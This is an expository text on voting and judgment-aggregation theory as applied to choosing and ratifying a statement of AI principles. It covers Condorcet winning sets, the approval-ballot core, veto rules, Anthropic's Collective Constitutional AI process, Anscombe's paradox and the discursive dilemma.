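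The impossibility theorem for pairwise proportionality applies only when there are at least k + 2 people. With k + 1, the body can satisfy pairwise proportionality by publishing any *k* of the submitted rankings, because leaving out one person removes at most one supporter from any pair.

The proof for four people and two orderings arranges 24 options in four rings of six. Around each ring, pairs that all four people support alternate with pairs that two people support. Both orderings must include every unanimous pair, and each two-person pair must be in at least one of them. If one ordering included none of a ring's two-person pairs, the other would have to include them all and would rank the ring's options in a circle. So each ordering must include at least one two-person pair from every ring. But all four people also agree on many pairs that connect the rings, and with those pairs included,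 any ordering that has a two-person pair from every ring would also rank options in a circle.

A weaker version of the test is easy to pass but may mean little. If each pair needs support from only half as many orderings, the body can pass by publishing any ordering and its exact reverse in equal numbers, without asking anyone. Halpern and colleagues do not know whether the body could always pass if it were allowed to fall one ordering short. If people's rankings are single-peaked, meaning they fit one shared line of principles, the body can always pass all three tests.

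### Using only rankings that people submitted

A body might prefer to publish rankings that real people hold, so that nobody can accuse it of inventing a viewpoint. But using only such rankings makes the tests harder to pass. Halpern and colleagues' example corresponds to four people and six principles.

| Person | Top two | Middle two | Bottom two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safety, honesty | privacy, fairness | openness, efficiency |
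| 2 | safety, honesty | fairness, privacy | efficiency, openness |
| 3 | honesty, safety | privacy, fairness | efficiency, openness |
| 4 | honesty, safety | fairness, privacy | openness, efficiency |

People split two to two on each of the three pairs, so two published orderings must include both views on each pair. But any two of these people agree on exactly one pair. Persons 1 and 2, for example, both put safety above honesty, so publishing their rankings would leave out the opposite view. Any other choice of two people has the same problem and fails all three tests.

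The body can pass them all by publishing person 1's ranking alongside "honesty, safety, fairness, privacy, efficiency, openness", which reverses person 1's view on each pair. Nobody submitted that second ordering, so the body should describe its orderings as a summary of the rankings it received, not as the views of particular groups.

### When the published orderings disagree

Even when a set of orderings passes all three tests, staff must still decide which ordering to follow. In the application that motivates Halpern and colleagues, each ordering stands for a measure of how good an AI system's answers are, and one proposal makes these measures a "jury" that votes on the final answer. A public body could let its orderings vote too. But if it has published three orderings for the 60 people and two for the 40, the larger group wins the vote on all ten pairs by three to two, even though the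 40 people have their share of the orderings.

Drawing one of the five orderings at random for each conflict would give the smaller group its way 40% of the time. But two journalists who asked for the same file could then get opposite answers.

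## Choosing a short list of principles without ranking them

An unranked list leaves open whether safety matters more than honesty, so it cannot contradict a majority about their order. The body only has to defend what it leaves out. Suppose the list has room for two principles, and 100 people hold the three rankings of the original cycle. If the body lists safety and honesty, 65 people can object that privacy matters more than safety. But 33 of them rank honesty first, so only the 32 who rank privacy first prefer it to both listed principles. If the body omitted safety instead, 35 people would prefer it to both listed principles, and if it omitted honesty, 33 would.

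A list is a *Condorcet winning set* if no majority prefers the same omitted option to everything on the list. Edith Elkind, Jérôme Lang and Abdallah Saffidine introduced the idea in 2011. All three pairs in the example qualify, although no single principle does.

### How many principles the list needs

Elkind, Lang and Saffidine also found a simple way to build such a list. The body starts with the principle that wins or ties the most pairwise comparisons, which must be at least half of its comparisons. It lists that principle, crosses out everything the principle beats or ties with, and repeats the step with the remaining principles until none are left. Every omitted principle loses to or ties with something on the list, so no majority can prefer it to every principle on the list.

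With 14 principles, the first choice eliminates at least seven others and leaves at most six. The second eliminates at least three more and leaves at most two. The third selects one of those and eliminates the other, so three principles are always enough for a menu of 14. By the same reasoning, two are enough for a menu of six and four for a menu of 30. The length of the list grows with the logarithm of the menu's size, so roughly doubling the menu adds one principle to the list.

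With a list of only two principles, a majority may still prefer some omitted principle to both listed ones. Suppose there are 15 principles, five each on safety, honesty and privacy. A third of the people rank the themes in the order safety, honesty, privacy, a third in the order honesty, privacy, safety, and a third in the order privacy, safety, honesty. Everyone prefers all the principles in a higher-ranked theme to all those in a lower-ranked one. Within each third, people divide equally among five orders of the principles in each theme, which are rotations of one another. If both listed principles come from the same theme, two thirds of the people prefer everything in one of the other themes. If the list has one safety principle and one honesty principle, two thirds rank safety above honesty, and four fifths of those people prefer the same other safety principle to the listed one, so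 53% of all the people prefer that omitted principle to both listed ones. The same problem arises with any other pair of themes.

*MILP the Gap* (Zilberstein, Martins and Berker, 2026) calculates the worst cases for short lists. Its program works with the share of people who hold each possible ranking, so the results apply to any number of people. The table shows the largest share of people who could still prefer some omitted principle to everything on the list, even if the body chooses the best list. Ranges mark cases where the computer ran out of time before finding the exact answer.

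| Principles on the menu | List of two | List of three | List of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 25% | – |
| 5 | 46.7% | 30% | 20% |
| 6 | 50% | 33.3% | 23.1% |
| 7 | 52.4% | 35.3–40% | 25% |
| 8 | 53.2–60% | 37.5–44.4% | 27.5–33.3% |

Seven is thus the smallest number of candidate principles for which every pair can fail. With six, the worst case is an exact tie, in which half the people prefer the omitted option. Some papers count a tie as a failure because they require that fewer than half prefer it.

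### Why five are always enough

The method of crossing out principles needs ever longer lists as menus get very long. But Charikar, Vetta and colleagues (2024), in *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority*, proved that six principles are enough for a menu of any length. Earlier work had implied a limit of 32. Song, Nguyen and Lin (2025), in *A Few Good Choices*, reduced the number to five.

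Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2026) give a shorter version of the proof in *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority*. Their version uses a lottery that draws one principle at random. We say a person rates a principle *highly* if they would prefer it to the lottery's draw with probability above some threshold *t*.

For each person, the chance that the lottery draws a principle they rate highly is at most 1 − *t*. So, on average, at most a share 1 − *t* of the people rate the drawn principle highly. A fixed-point theorem shows that we can choose the lottery's chances so that it draws only the principles that the most people rate highly, apart from a technicality about principles exactly at the threshold. Those principles therefore have the support of at most 1 − *t* of the people, and every other principle has no more support than they do.

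A list can be made by drawing *k* principles independently from this lottery. The list *covers* a person if it includes a principle they like at least as much as every principle they don't rate highly. Each draw covers a given person with a probability of at least 1 − *t*, so all *k* draws fail to cover them with a probability of at most *t*ᵏ. At least one possible list must therefore leave at most a share *t*ᵏ of the people uncovered.

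Anyone who prefers an omitted principle to the whole list is either uncovered or rates that principle highly. These two groups make up at most 1 − *t* + *t*ᵏ of the total. For five principles, this bound is smallest when *t* is about 0.669. At most 33.1% then rate the omitted principle highly and at most 13.4% are uncovered, so at most 46.5% prefer it to the whole list. The exact minimum is 1 − 4/5^(5/4). The bound is 52.8% for four principles, 61.5% for three and 75% for two.

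The theorem matters less to a public body than its generality suggests. Crossing out principles already produces a list of five or fewer from any menu of up to 62. The theorem adds a margin below one half and covers menus of hundreds of statements. Its proof shows only that a good list exists, but when the menu is short, a computer can find one by trying every possible list. A menu of 20 principles, for example, has 15,504 possible lists of five.

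### Between three and five

Nobody has found a profile that needs four principles. The example with three themes extends to longer lists if there is one more theme than there are places. As the number of principles in each theme grows, the share of people who prefer an omitted principle to the best list approaches 2/(*k* + 1), which is two thirds for two places, one half for three and 40% for four. Charikar and several co-authors conjecture that no profile forces a larger share. If they are right, three principles are always enough.

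Zilberstein and colleagues confirm the conjecture for menus of up to eight options. They also prove it for lists that include at least eight ninths of the menu, but this result applies only to long lists.

Another approach is to restrict how people form their rankings. *Condorcet-Winning Sets and Peer Selection in Planar Metric Elections* (de Azevedo and Hennebelle, 2026) places people and options on a flat map, where everyone prefers the options nearest to them. Four options always suffice if distance is measured in a straight line, as the sum of the differences along the map's two dimensions, or as the larger of those two differences. An earlier version claimed that three suffice for the last two measures, but this was later corrected.

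De Azevedo and Hennebelle prove that with these last two measures, three options are enough when the options are the people's own positions. This would be the case if everyone submitted the draft they liked best and the body chose among those drafts. Most surveys of principles do not work this way, and two dimensions may not describe people's values well enough for any of these results to apply.

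### How little a majority guarantee promises

If 51 of 100 people rank safety first, safety alone is a Condorcet winning set, whatever the other 49 want. The definition also counts a person as favoring the list over an omitted principle if they prefer any one of the listed principles to it, even if they dislike the rest.

Song and colleagues therefore consider a stricter test, in which people compare an omitted option with their second or third favourite on the list. A list may need at least five principles to ensure that, for any omitted principle, at least half the people prefer two listed ones to it, and 19 are always enough. Another strict test requires a single listed principle that a majority prefers to the omitted one. No fixed length is always enough to pass this test. If the threshold is lowered from a majority to 49%, some fixed length is always enough, but the best bound they report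 is 3,927 principles.

### Giving each group its share of the places

A body that wants to protect minorities can use approval ballots, on which people tick every principle they accept. If there are 100 people and five places on the list, a group of 20 deserves one place, a group of 40 deserves two, and so on. A group can object to a list if it can name other principles, no more than the number of places it deserves, and each of its members approves more of those than of the principles on the list. A list is in the *core* if no group can object.

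Suppose 60 people approve safety, honesty, fairness, openness and efficiency, while the other 40 approve privacy, consent and dignity. A list of the five principles with the most approvals would include only the larger group's principles. The smaller group could object by naming privacy and consent, which would give each member two principles they approve instead of none. A list with three of the larger group's principles and two of the smaller group's is in the core.

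The corresponding guarantee fails for rankings. If people care only about their favourite principle on the list, a list of five is in the core if no 20 people prefer the same omitted principle to all five. But for some sets of rankings, every list of five omits a principle that almost 33 people prefer to all five.

Becker, Greger and Peters (2026) prove in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* that the core is never empty for approval ballots, answering a question researchers had asked since 2017. The AI model GPT-6 Astra found the proof and the voting rule behind it during a long session with them. The ABCVotingLean project has checked the existence theorem in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs.

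### The four payment conditions

The proof gives each person an imaginary budget of one unit. A list is in the core if people can divide their budgets so that they meet four conditions. For 100 people and five places, the conditions are as follows.

- Each person divides their unit between payments to listed principles they approve and a reserve.
- Nobody pays more for any one principle than they keep in reserve.
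- The supporters of any omitted principle together hold less than 20 units in reserve.
- No listed principle receives more than 20 units.

In the example, each of the 60 people can pay a quarter of a unit to each of their three listed principles and keep a quarter. Each of the other 40 can pay a third of a unit to each of their two listed principles and keep a third. No listed principle then receives more than 15 units, and the supporters of an omitted principle have at most 15 left. If the larger group had taken all five places, the 40 people would still have all 40 of their units, which would break the third condition.

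To see why the conditions prevent objections, suppose a group of 40 names two principles that all its members prefer to the list. Suppose also that members keep paying for any named principle already on the list, and pay their whole reserve to each named principle they approve that is not on it. Every member gains more approved principles than they lose. Because each member's reserve is at least as large as any of their payments, the new payments replace the lost ones with at least one reserve left over. Each member therefore spends at least one unit, and the group spends at least 40. But under the last two conditions, the two named principles must receive less than 40 in total, so the objection is impossible.

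### Finding a list that meets the conditions

An older rule, proportional approval voting, comes close. The Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed it in 1895. For each person, it gives a list one point for the first principle on it that they approve, half a point for the second, a third for the third and so on, then chooses the list with the most points. If people divide their budgets evenly among the listed principles they approve and their reserve, the winning list meets the first three conditions.

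It can fail the last one. Suppose a list has eight places and 100 people form four groups of 25. Group 1 approves principles A, B and C, and group 2 approves A, B and D. Groups 3 and 4 approve the same six other principles. A list with A, B and those six ties for the most points. But groups 1 and 2 can afford four places together, and with A, B, C and D each member would have three approved principles instead of two. If each member split one unit evenly over those three, the 50 members would together pay 16.7 units for A and 16.7 for B, although a place should cost only 12.5.

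Becker and colleagues solve this by choosing the list and the payments together. Their *harmonic entropy rule* allows only payments that meet the first, second and fourth conditions, and gives each person a score that is higher when the budget is divided more evenly. If the division is perfectly even, the score equals Thiele's. For example, a person who approves two listed principles scores 1.5 if the budget is divided into three equal parts, but about 1.3 if it is divided into a reserve of one half and payments of one third and one sixth. The rule chooses the list with the highest total score.

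The remaining condition follows from a swap argument. Suppose the supporters of an omitted principle hold at least 20 units in reserve. When a principle joins the list, its supporters can contribute to it by reducing their largest shares to a common level. Under the scoring formula, this raises each supporter's score by exactly their old reserve. Adding the principle therefore raises the total score by at least 20, even if contributions are limited to 20 units.

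The list now has six principles, so one must be removed. People first spend as much of their reserves as they can on principles that have received less than 20 units. Since there are only 100 units, at least one of the six principles receives no more than 16.7, and removing it lowers the total score by no more than that. The swap gains at least 3.3, which is impossible if the original list had the highest score. So no omitted principle can have supporters with 20 units in reserve.

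The argument works for any list that no single swap improves by 3.3 or more. A computer can find such a list by starting with any five principles and making swaps that each gain at least half that amount, until none remain. This takes at most 137 swaps. The running time is polynomial, so it grows moderately as people and principles are added. Finding the highest-scoring list is NP-hard, so no fast method is likely to exist, but the body does not need that list.

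The body can also publish the payments, which let anyone confirm by addition that a list is in the core. Testing an arbitrary list for objections is hard because there are so many possible groups.

Peters had shown in 2025 that Thiele's rule, with suitable tie-breaking, finds a list in the core for up to eight places. The existence result was therefore already known for a five-place statement, and the new theorem matters more for long documents.

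### What a place on the list is worth

Because the list is unranked, officials could resolve every conflict in favour of the other three principles. The 40 people in the example would then gain very little from the two places they won.

The guarantees also cover only the principles on the menu. If nobody proposed accessibility, a list without it can be in the core even if all 100 people would have approved accessibility. Whoever writes the first proposals and removes unsuitable ones therefore influences the result in a way that no later calculation can correct.

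Near-duplicates cause problems for both guarantees. In the example with 15 principles, two places were too few only because each theme contained several competing principles. If the body had merged each theme into one principle, any two of the merged principles would have been enough. With approval ballots, "privacy" and "confidentiality" can fill both places that 40 people deserve while giving them little more than one principle. If an editor merges the two after the vote instead of before it, those 40 people are left with one place.

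### When a minority strongly rejects a principle

An approval ballot shows who rejects a principle but not how strongly. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study this problem, which they call *collective consent*. They ask which options a society should accept at all, without fixing how many. People report both which options they approve and how they compare them.

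One of their rules, the *disapproval veto core*, lets a group block an option if all its members disapprove of it and all prefer the same, large enough share of the options to it. The larger the group, the smaller that share can be. With ten principles, 25 people out of 100 can block openness if they all disapprove of it and prefer the same eight principles to it. If they all rank it last, 11 people are enough. Disapproval alone is not enough, because people who reject openness for different reasons may agree on few of the principles they prefer to it.

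This rule protects minorities but does not require much support. In data from political surveys, it typically accepted at least one candidate whom only about 4% of people approved. Dong and colleagues therefore propose the *approval-weighted veto core*, which compares the size of the objecting group with the number of people who approve the option. If 75 people approve openness, the 25 need to share only seven principles that they prefer to it. If only 55 approve it, six are enough. An option that more people reject than approve is always excluded.

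They tested the rules on 319 cases in which people had ranked four AI-generated answers to an ethical question and could mark answers as unacceptable. In 50 cases, accepting every answer that at least half the people approved meant accepting one that a minority was entitled to block. In 52 cases, the disapproval veto core accepted an answer that fewer than half the people approved. The approval-weighted version did neither, as its definition guarantees. The other rules' failures are therefore common in real data, not just in contrived examples.

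Dong and colleagues also suggest withholding consent when a clearly better option exists. This makes sense when the options are rival answers to one question, but much less when they are principles, because a list shouldn't leave out honesty just because everyone approves of safety.

A veto can also conflict with the core. Forty people may deserve a place on the list for a principle that 25 others are entitled to block. The body could apply the vetoes first and choose a list in the core from the principles that remained, but the guarantee to the 40 people would then cover only those principles. The body should tell participants before they vote that vetoes come first.

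### Anthropic's public constitution

*Collective Constitutional AI* gives a practical example of these choices, from a process that the AI company Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project. The organisers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants could agree with a statement, disagree or pass, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

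The organisers had written 21 statements to start the process. They removed duplicates, offensive or unclear statements, and those they considered irrelevant, such as a request that the AI report illegal activity. That left 275 statements, so the average participant, who cast about 38 votes, judged only a small share of them.

One of the two opinion groups was nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement's group-aware consensus score was the product of the two groups' agreement rates. The scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. To make the result comparable with Anthropic's existing constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas, the organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95, which put the cutoff at 0.723. They then merged similar statements by hand so that repetition would not give an idea extra weight.

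*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law paper, describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". This is true in that most participants agreed with the selected statements, but the larger group could not impose a statement alone. Neither group's agreement rate can exceed 1, so a product of 0.723 requires at least 72.3% agreement in both groups.

The rule therefore favors statements that both groups support, while the core gives each group a share of the list. If 95% of the smaller group and 40% of the larger one agreed with a statement, it would score 0.38 and fail, however important it was to the smaller group. Under the core, with 95 places on the list, about 11 of the 1,002 participants could claim a place, provided they agreed with nothing on the list.

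Bachmann and colleagues criticised this process for lacking formal guarantees. The criticism is fair, but it does not mean that the constitution would fail the test. Members of both groups probably agreed with more than 70% of the selected statements on average, and a third of the participants would be entitled to only about a third of the places. Those participants could therefore object only if each of them agreed with unusually few of the selected statements. Nobody can check this directly, because most participants never voted on most of the statements.

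The cutoff protects a minority less if the software did not identify it as a group. If 14% of each opinion group rejected a statement and everyone else agreed, the statement would score 0.74 and enter the constitution. Under the disapproval veto core, that 14% could block the statement if they all ranked it below the same 87% of the menu. The survey recorded only agreement, disagreement and passes, so the organisers could not tell such a minority from people with mild and unrelated doubts.

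## When every principle has a majority but the whole statement does not

Once the body has chosen its principles, it may ask people to ratify the draft. They can vote on each clause separately or on the whole text, and the two methods can give conflicting results. Suppose five council members consider a draft with three clauses, each committing the body to one principle.

| Member | Safety | Honesty | Privacy | Whole draft |
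|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | against |
| 2 | no | yes | no | against |
| 3 | no | no | yes | against |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | for |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | for |

Each clause passes by three votes to two. But three of the five members each reject two of the three clauses. If members vote for a draft only when they accept most of its clauses, this draft fails by three votes to two. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described this paradox in 1976.

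This happens because support is concentrated in a few people. Of the 15 votes on clauses, nine are favourable, and members 4 and 5 cast six of those nine.

The example assumes that members consider the clauses equally important and dislike an unwanted clause as much as they like a wanted one. This is plausible when each clause requires staff to do something. If member 1 cares mainly about safety and thinks the other two clauses are harmless, they will vote for the draft and it will pass.

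### Ostrogorski's paradox

A related paradox is named after Ostrogorski, who criticised party politics in 1902. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, gives an example with three voters and two parties that disagree on economic, social and foreign policy. Two voters each agree with the Plain Party on two of the three issues, so it wins by two votes to one. Yet two voters agree with the Mountain Party on economic policy, and a different two agree with it on foreign policy.

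In Anscombe's paradox, the losing side holds the majority view on every issue, while Ostrogorski's paradox only requires this on most issues. Anscombe's paradox does not occur in Grandi's example, because each voter would support a platform that combined the majority view on all three issues.

*Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) defines Ostrogorski's paradox differently, as any case in which the clause-by-clause result loses a vote against some other statement. Under this definition, Anscombe's paradox is the extreme case, in which the result loses to its exact opposite.

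This definition matters if the council allows amendments. Suppose the draft also contains clauses on openness and fairness that all five members accept. Everyone accepts at least three of the five clauses, so the council ratifies the draft unanimously. But if somebody proposes deleting safety, honesty and privacy together, members 1, 2 and 3 each lose one clause they want and two they don't, so the amendment passes by three votes to two. The council can then restore the three clauses one at a time, each by three votes to two, and return to the original draft, which completes a majority cycle among whole statements.

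Baharav and colleagues point out that a statement that goes against the majority on any clause loses to the same statement with that clause changed. Only the clause-by-clause result can therefore be unbeaten, so if it loses to another statement, every possible statement loses to some other. The council can avoid the cycle by allowing amendments to only one clause at a time.

### When the paradoxes cannot occur

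In *Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths*, Wagner (1983) proved that Anscombe's paradox cannot occur if the majorities for the clauses average at least three quarters. For a draft to fail, its opponents must outnumber its supporters. Opponents accept fewer than half of the clauses, supporters may accept all of them, and anyone who accepts exactly half abstains. If a draft fails, people therefore accept, on average, less than three quarters of the clauses. This result is unrelated to the three-quarters result for Kemeny's rule, which concerns rankings.

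The same count gives a lower threshold for short drafts. An opponent of a three-clause draft accepts at most one clause, so an average majority of two thirds is enough. For drafts of five or ten clauses, 70% is enough. A draft with one contested clause can still meet the threshold if the other clauses are popular, since majorities of 55%, 80% and 90% average 75%.

A draft can still lose to an amendment when the average support for its clauses is high. In the example with five clauses, the majorities average 76%, but the three contested clauses have only 60% each and lose when members vote on them together. Baharav and colleagues prove that no rival statement can beat a draft if each clause has the support of at least three quarters of members.

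Anscombe's paradox also cannot occur if every pair of people differs on less than √2 − 1, or about 41.4%, of the clauses, a result by Laffond and Lainé that Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2023) report in *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote*. With ten clauses, no two people may differ on more than four. Even in a large consultation, one pair of people with opposed views breaks this condition. Wagner's rule is more practical because it needs only the total vote for each clause.

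### How much of the draft a majority will support

If the draft fails, the council can look for a similar statement that would pass. In the original example, dropping privacy is enough, because only member 3 then votes against the draft. Members 1 and 2 now agree with it on two points out of three, since it includes one clause each of them wants and leaves out privacy, which neither wants.

Fritsch and Wattenhofer (2022), in *The Price of Majority Support*, prove that with *t* clauses, there is always a majority-supported statement that agrees with the clause-by-clause result on at least (t+1)/2 of them, rounded up. That minimum is two clauses out of three, three out of five, or six out of ten.

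For three clauses, we can prove this by weighting four drafts. The full draft has a weight of 3, and each of the three two-clause drafts has a weight of 1. Someone who accepts one clause supports the two shorter drafts that include it, for a total weight of 2. Someone who accepts two clauses supports the full draft and the draft containing just those two, for a total of 4. Someone who accepts all three supports every draft, for a total of 6, and someone who accepts none supports no draft.

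Each person's total is therefore twice the number of clauses they accept. Since at least half the people accept each clause, people accept at least 1.5 clauses on average, so the average total is at least 3 out of a possible 6. If each of the four drafts had the support of less than half the people, the average would be below 3, so at least one draft must have the support of half the people or more.

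For some profiles, the council can do no better than the guarantee. Suppose 19 people vote on ten clauses. Nine accept every clause, and the other ten each accept only one, with no two choosing the same clause. Each clause then passes by ten votes to nine, but any statement with seven or more clauses fails by ten votes to nine.

Another reasonable measure is how many individual votes a statement matches, because dropping a popular clause disappoints more people than dropping a contested one. In an example by Fritsch and Wattenhofer, nine people vote on seven clauses. Three clauses have five supporters each and four have six. The full draft matches 39 of the 63 individual votes, but five people oppose it. Dropping one of the clauses with six supporters produces a statement that a majority supports and that matches 36 votes. Dropping two of the clauses with five supporters also wins a majority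 but matches 37 votes, so it is the better choice by this measure even though it removes more clauses.

Constantinescu and Wattenhofer give a fast method for finding a statement that keeps the guaranteed number of clauses. Deciding whether any statement that keeps one more clause would have majority support is NP-hard. That difficulty matters little for a short value statement, because ten clauses make only 1,024 possible statements and a computer can check them all.

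### When people weigh the clauses differently

People may also disagree about how much each clause matters. Baharav and colleagues show that if everyone agrees on the weights, there is still always a statement with majority support that matches the clause-by-clause result on more than half of the total weight.

If people have their own weights, the guarantee can fail badly even when there are only two sets of weights. In this example, which uses the same construction as the proof, all 100 people accept honesty. Forty-nine also accept safety and give it 90% of their weight, while the other 51 reject safety and give it 80% of theirs. If the body decides each clause by adding up the weights, safety wins by 4,410 to 4,080. But the 51 people will vote against any statement that includes it. Every statement with majority support therefore contradicts the weighted result on safety, which carries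 about 85% of the total weight.

The conflict arises because the body counts weights when it decides on clauses but counts people when it ratifies the statement. If it counted people both times, safety would lose by 51 to 49, and the resulting statement would pass by the same margin. A body that wants strong feelings to count for more should therefore expect some trouble ratifying its statement, especially if one clause matters much more than the others. If no clause has more than 10% of the average weight, some statement with majority support agrees with the weighted result on clauses that carry at least 45% of that weight. Wagner's rule still holds if the body uses people's weights to calculate the average majority.

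### Principles that imply a verdict

The clauses so far have been independent, so people could accept any combination of them. But when staff apply principles to a case, accepting some judgements commits them to others. Suppose the body releases a file if and only if the public needs it to understand what happened and releasing it would not breach anyone's privacy. Three officials consider the care-home file.

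| Official | The public needs it | No breach of privacy | Release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each official applies the rule correctly. Yet a majority accepts each of the two reasons for releasing the file, and a majority votes to withhold it. Legal scholars discovered this problem in courts with several judges, and it is now called the *discursive dilemma*. *Judgment aggregation* is the study of how groups can combine such connected judgments.

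Grandi shows that several voting paradoxes have the same structure. In Ostrogorski's paradox, "I support this party" follows from a voter's views on the issues, just as "A above C" follows from "A above B" and "B above C" in a majority cycle. Grandi proves that when the number of voters is odd, majority voting always respects a logical requirement if and only if the requirement can be broken into parts that each involve at most two questions.

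If everyone's own views satisfy the requirement "a statement that lists consent must also list privacy", majority votes on each question cannot break it, because it involves only two questions. If one majority wanted to list consent and another wanted to omit privacy, at least one person would belong to both, and that person's views would break the requirement. The rule for releasing files connects three questions, and three majorities may have no member in common, so the majority results can break the rule even when no one's own views do.

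### List and Pettit's theorem

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) proves that the problem extends beyond majority voting. If two or more people judge at least two independent propositions and whether both are true, no rule can meet three conditions and always produce collective judgements that are complete, consistent and include everything they imply.

- **Universal domain.** The rule accepts every combination of individually rational judgements.
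- **Anonymity.** It does not matter who holds which judgements.
- **Systematicity.** The rule treats all propositions alike, and the group's judgement on each depends only on people's judgements on that proposition.

The officials' case is enough to prove the theorem for three people. "The public needs it", "there is no breach of privacy" and "do not release it" each have two supporters. Anonymity and systematicity therefore require the group to accept all three or none of them. Accepting all three is inconsistent. If the group accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "release it", which implies that the public needs the file, a claim the group has not accepted.

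Later work weakens systematicity by allowing different rules for different propositions, provided the group's judgement on each proposition still depends only on people's judgements on that proposition. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (2026) restates the result that, under certain conditions, a rule that meets this weaker requirement and follows unanimous judgements must be a dictatorship. It also connects the result to Arrow's theorem by treating a ranking as a set of judgements such as "A is better than B".

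The same problem can arise when the answers are numbers instead of yes or no. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives an example in which three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Multiplying the median estimates of the first two quantities gives a total of €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of the total is €2,900 billion.

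### Deciding by premises or by conclusions

The body releases the file if it votes on the two reasons and lets the rule determine the outcome, but withholds it if it votes only on the outcome.

Deciding by premises suits a body that has to explain its decisions, because a majority supports each reason it gives. The body can also apply those reasons to later cases. If it votes only on the outcome, it may have no explanation that a majority accepts. For example, Officials 2 and 3 both want to withhold the file, but each rejects the other's reason.

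However, deciding by premises can produce an outcome that nobody wants. List and Pettit describe three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different premise, so every premise passes by two to one. The group therefore gives up the pay rise, although all three employees oppose doing so.

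People may also disagree about which judgements are the premises. One official may be confident about the principles and infer that the body should release the file, while another may be confident that releasing it would be wrong and infer that one of the principles needs an exception. List and Pettit note that a group can restore consistency either by overriding the vote on the conclusion or by giving up a premise. A body that is still drafting its statement can easily do the latter, by trying the draft on a few realistic cases and reconsidering the wording if most people reject the verdicts.

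Deciding by premises also gives people a reason to misreport their views. If official 2 falsely says the public does not need the file, that premise fails and the body withholds the file, as official 2 wanted. Dietrich and List prove that a rule immune to such manipulation must decide each question using only people's judgements on that question. With three or more connected questions, no such rule can also be consistent, treat people equally and be neutral between two competing sets of judgements.

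Requiring a larger majority avoids contradictions but can leave questions unanswered. With *k* propositions, majorities above (k−1)/k are always consistent, for the same reason that majorities above (m−1)/m cannot form a cycle. The officials judge three propositions, so a judgement needs more than two thirds of the votes. No judgement has that much support, so all three propositions remain undecided.

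### Judging principles singly and together

The models of ratification above assume that people judge a statement by counting the clauses they agree with. *Beyond Preferences*, the January 2026 comparison of two AI constitutions, casts doubt on this assumption. Each constitution had ten principles. Software inferred the first constitution's principles from people's choices between pairs of AI answers. The researchers drew five of the second constitution's principles from the reasons people had written for such choices, and five from people's general statements about how AI should behave.

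The researchers recruited 101 adults living in the United States and randomly assigned 51 of them to compare the two constitutions side by side.

| Question | Prefer the one based on reasons and values | Prefer the one based on choices | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal preference | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Governing AI for the US population | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Moral grounding | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Coherence | 25 | 9 | 16 |
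| Acceptable to a diverse community | 25 | 10 | 16 |

The other 50 people each rated six principles, three from each constitution, without seeing the full lists. On a five-point scale of personal agreement, principles from the constitution based on reasons and values averaged 4.44, and those from the losing constitution averaged 4.57. The losing constitution's principles scored slightly higher on all nine measures, although most of the differences were within the margin of error.

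The contents of the lists may explain this. Nearly all the principles inferred from choices concern style, and several repeat each other, such as "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer" and "Provide detailed informative content about the topic". Each is easy to agree with, but the list does not mention accuracy, harm or bias, and someone who sees one principle at a time cannot notice what is missing. All 70 written explanations that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the constitution based on reasons and values.

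This is not an example of Anscombe's paradox, which would require a majority to reject a statement whose clauses each had majority support. These participants only chose between two statements. The ratings also suggest that the paradox would not arise for either constitution. An average of 4.44 requires at least 70% of the ratings to express agreement, even if all the others are neutral. That is enough to exclude the paradox for a statement with ten clauses, although the estimate is uncertain with so few participants. The study does not illustrate the discursive dilemma either, because nobody judged what the principles implied for particular cases.

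It does suggest that people care about how well a list covers the subject, which counting clauses does not measure. But the two groups also answered different kinds of questions. Most individual ratings were near the top of the scale, which left little room for differences to appear, while a side-by-side comparison can reveal even a slight preference. Some of the gap may therefore come from asking people to compare rather than rate. Having people rate each whole constitution separately, or compare individual principles side by side, would have tested this.

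A body preparing for ratification can learn more by asking the same people to vote on each clause, on the whole draft and on a rival draft. If the whole draft gets less support than expected from the clause votes, voters' written reasons may show whether something is missing.

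## How many rankings a few weighted principles can reproduce

A body that has ratified its statement of principles can turn it into a scoring system. For example, staff with a backlog of records requests can rank them by a weighted sum of each request's scores on the principles, as in the linear rules of Baharav and colleagues. Fixed weights resolve the conflicts that an unranked list of principles leaves open, but they can produce only some of the possible rankings.

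### Counting the reachable orderings

With two principles, we can draw any pair of weights as an arrow on paper. Only the arrow's direction matters, because doubling both weights doubles every total and leaves the ranking unchanged. Two cases have equal totals only when the arrow points in one of two opposite directions, so each pair of cases changes order twice as we turn the arrow through a full circle. Ten cases make 45 pairs, so the arrow passes through at most 90 of the 3,628,800 possible orderings.

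Half of the 90 rankings are the other half in reverse. If the body rules out negative weights, so that a case never loses points for doing better on a principle, at most 46 remain.

*The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space* (Cover, 1967) calculates the maximum number of orderings that weighting *d* principles can produce, adding cases one at a time. With three principles, ten cases have at most 1,742 reachable orderings. An eleventh case forms a new pair with each of the ten, and each pair adds up to 90 orderings, the maximum for ten cases with two principles. The maximum for eleven cases is therefore 1,742 + 10 × 90 = 2,642.

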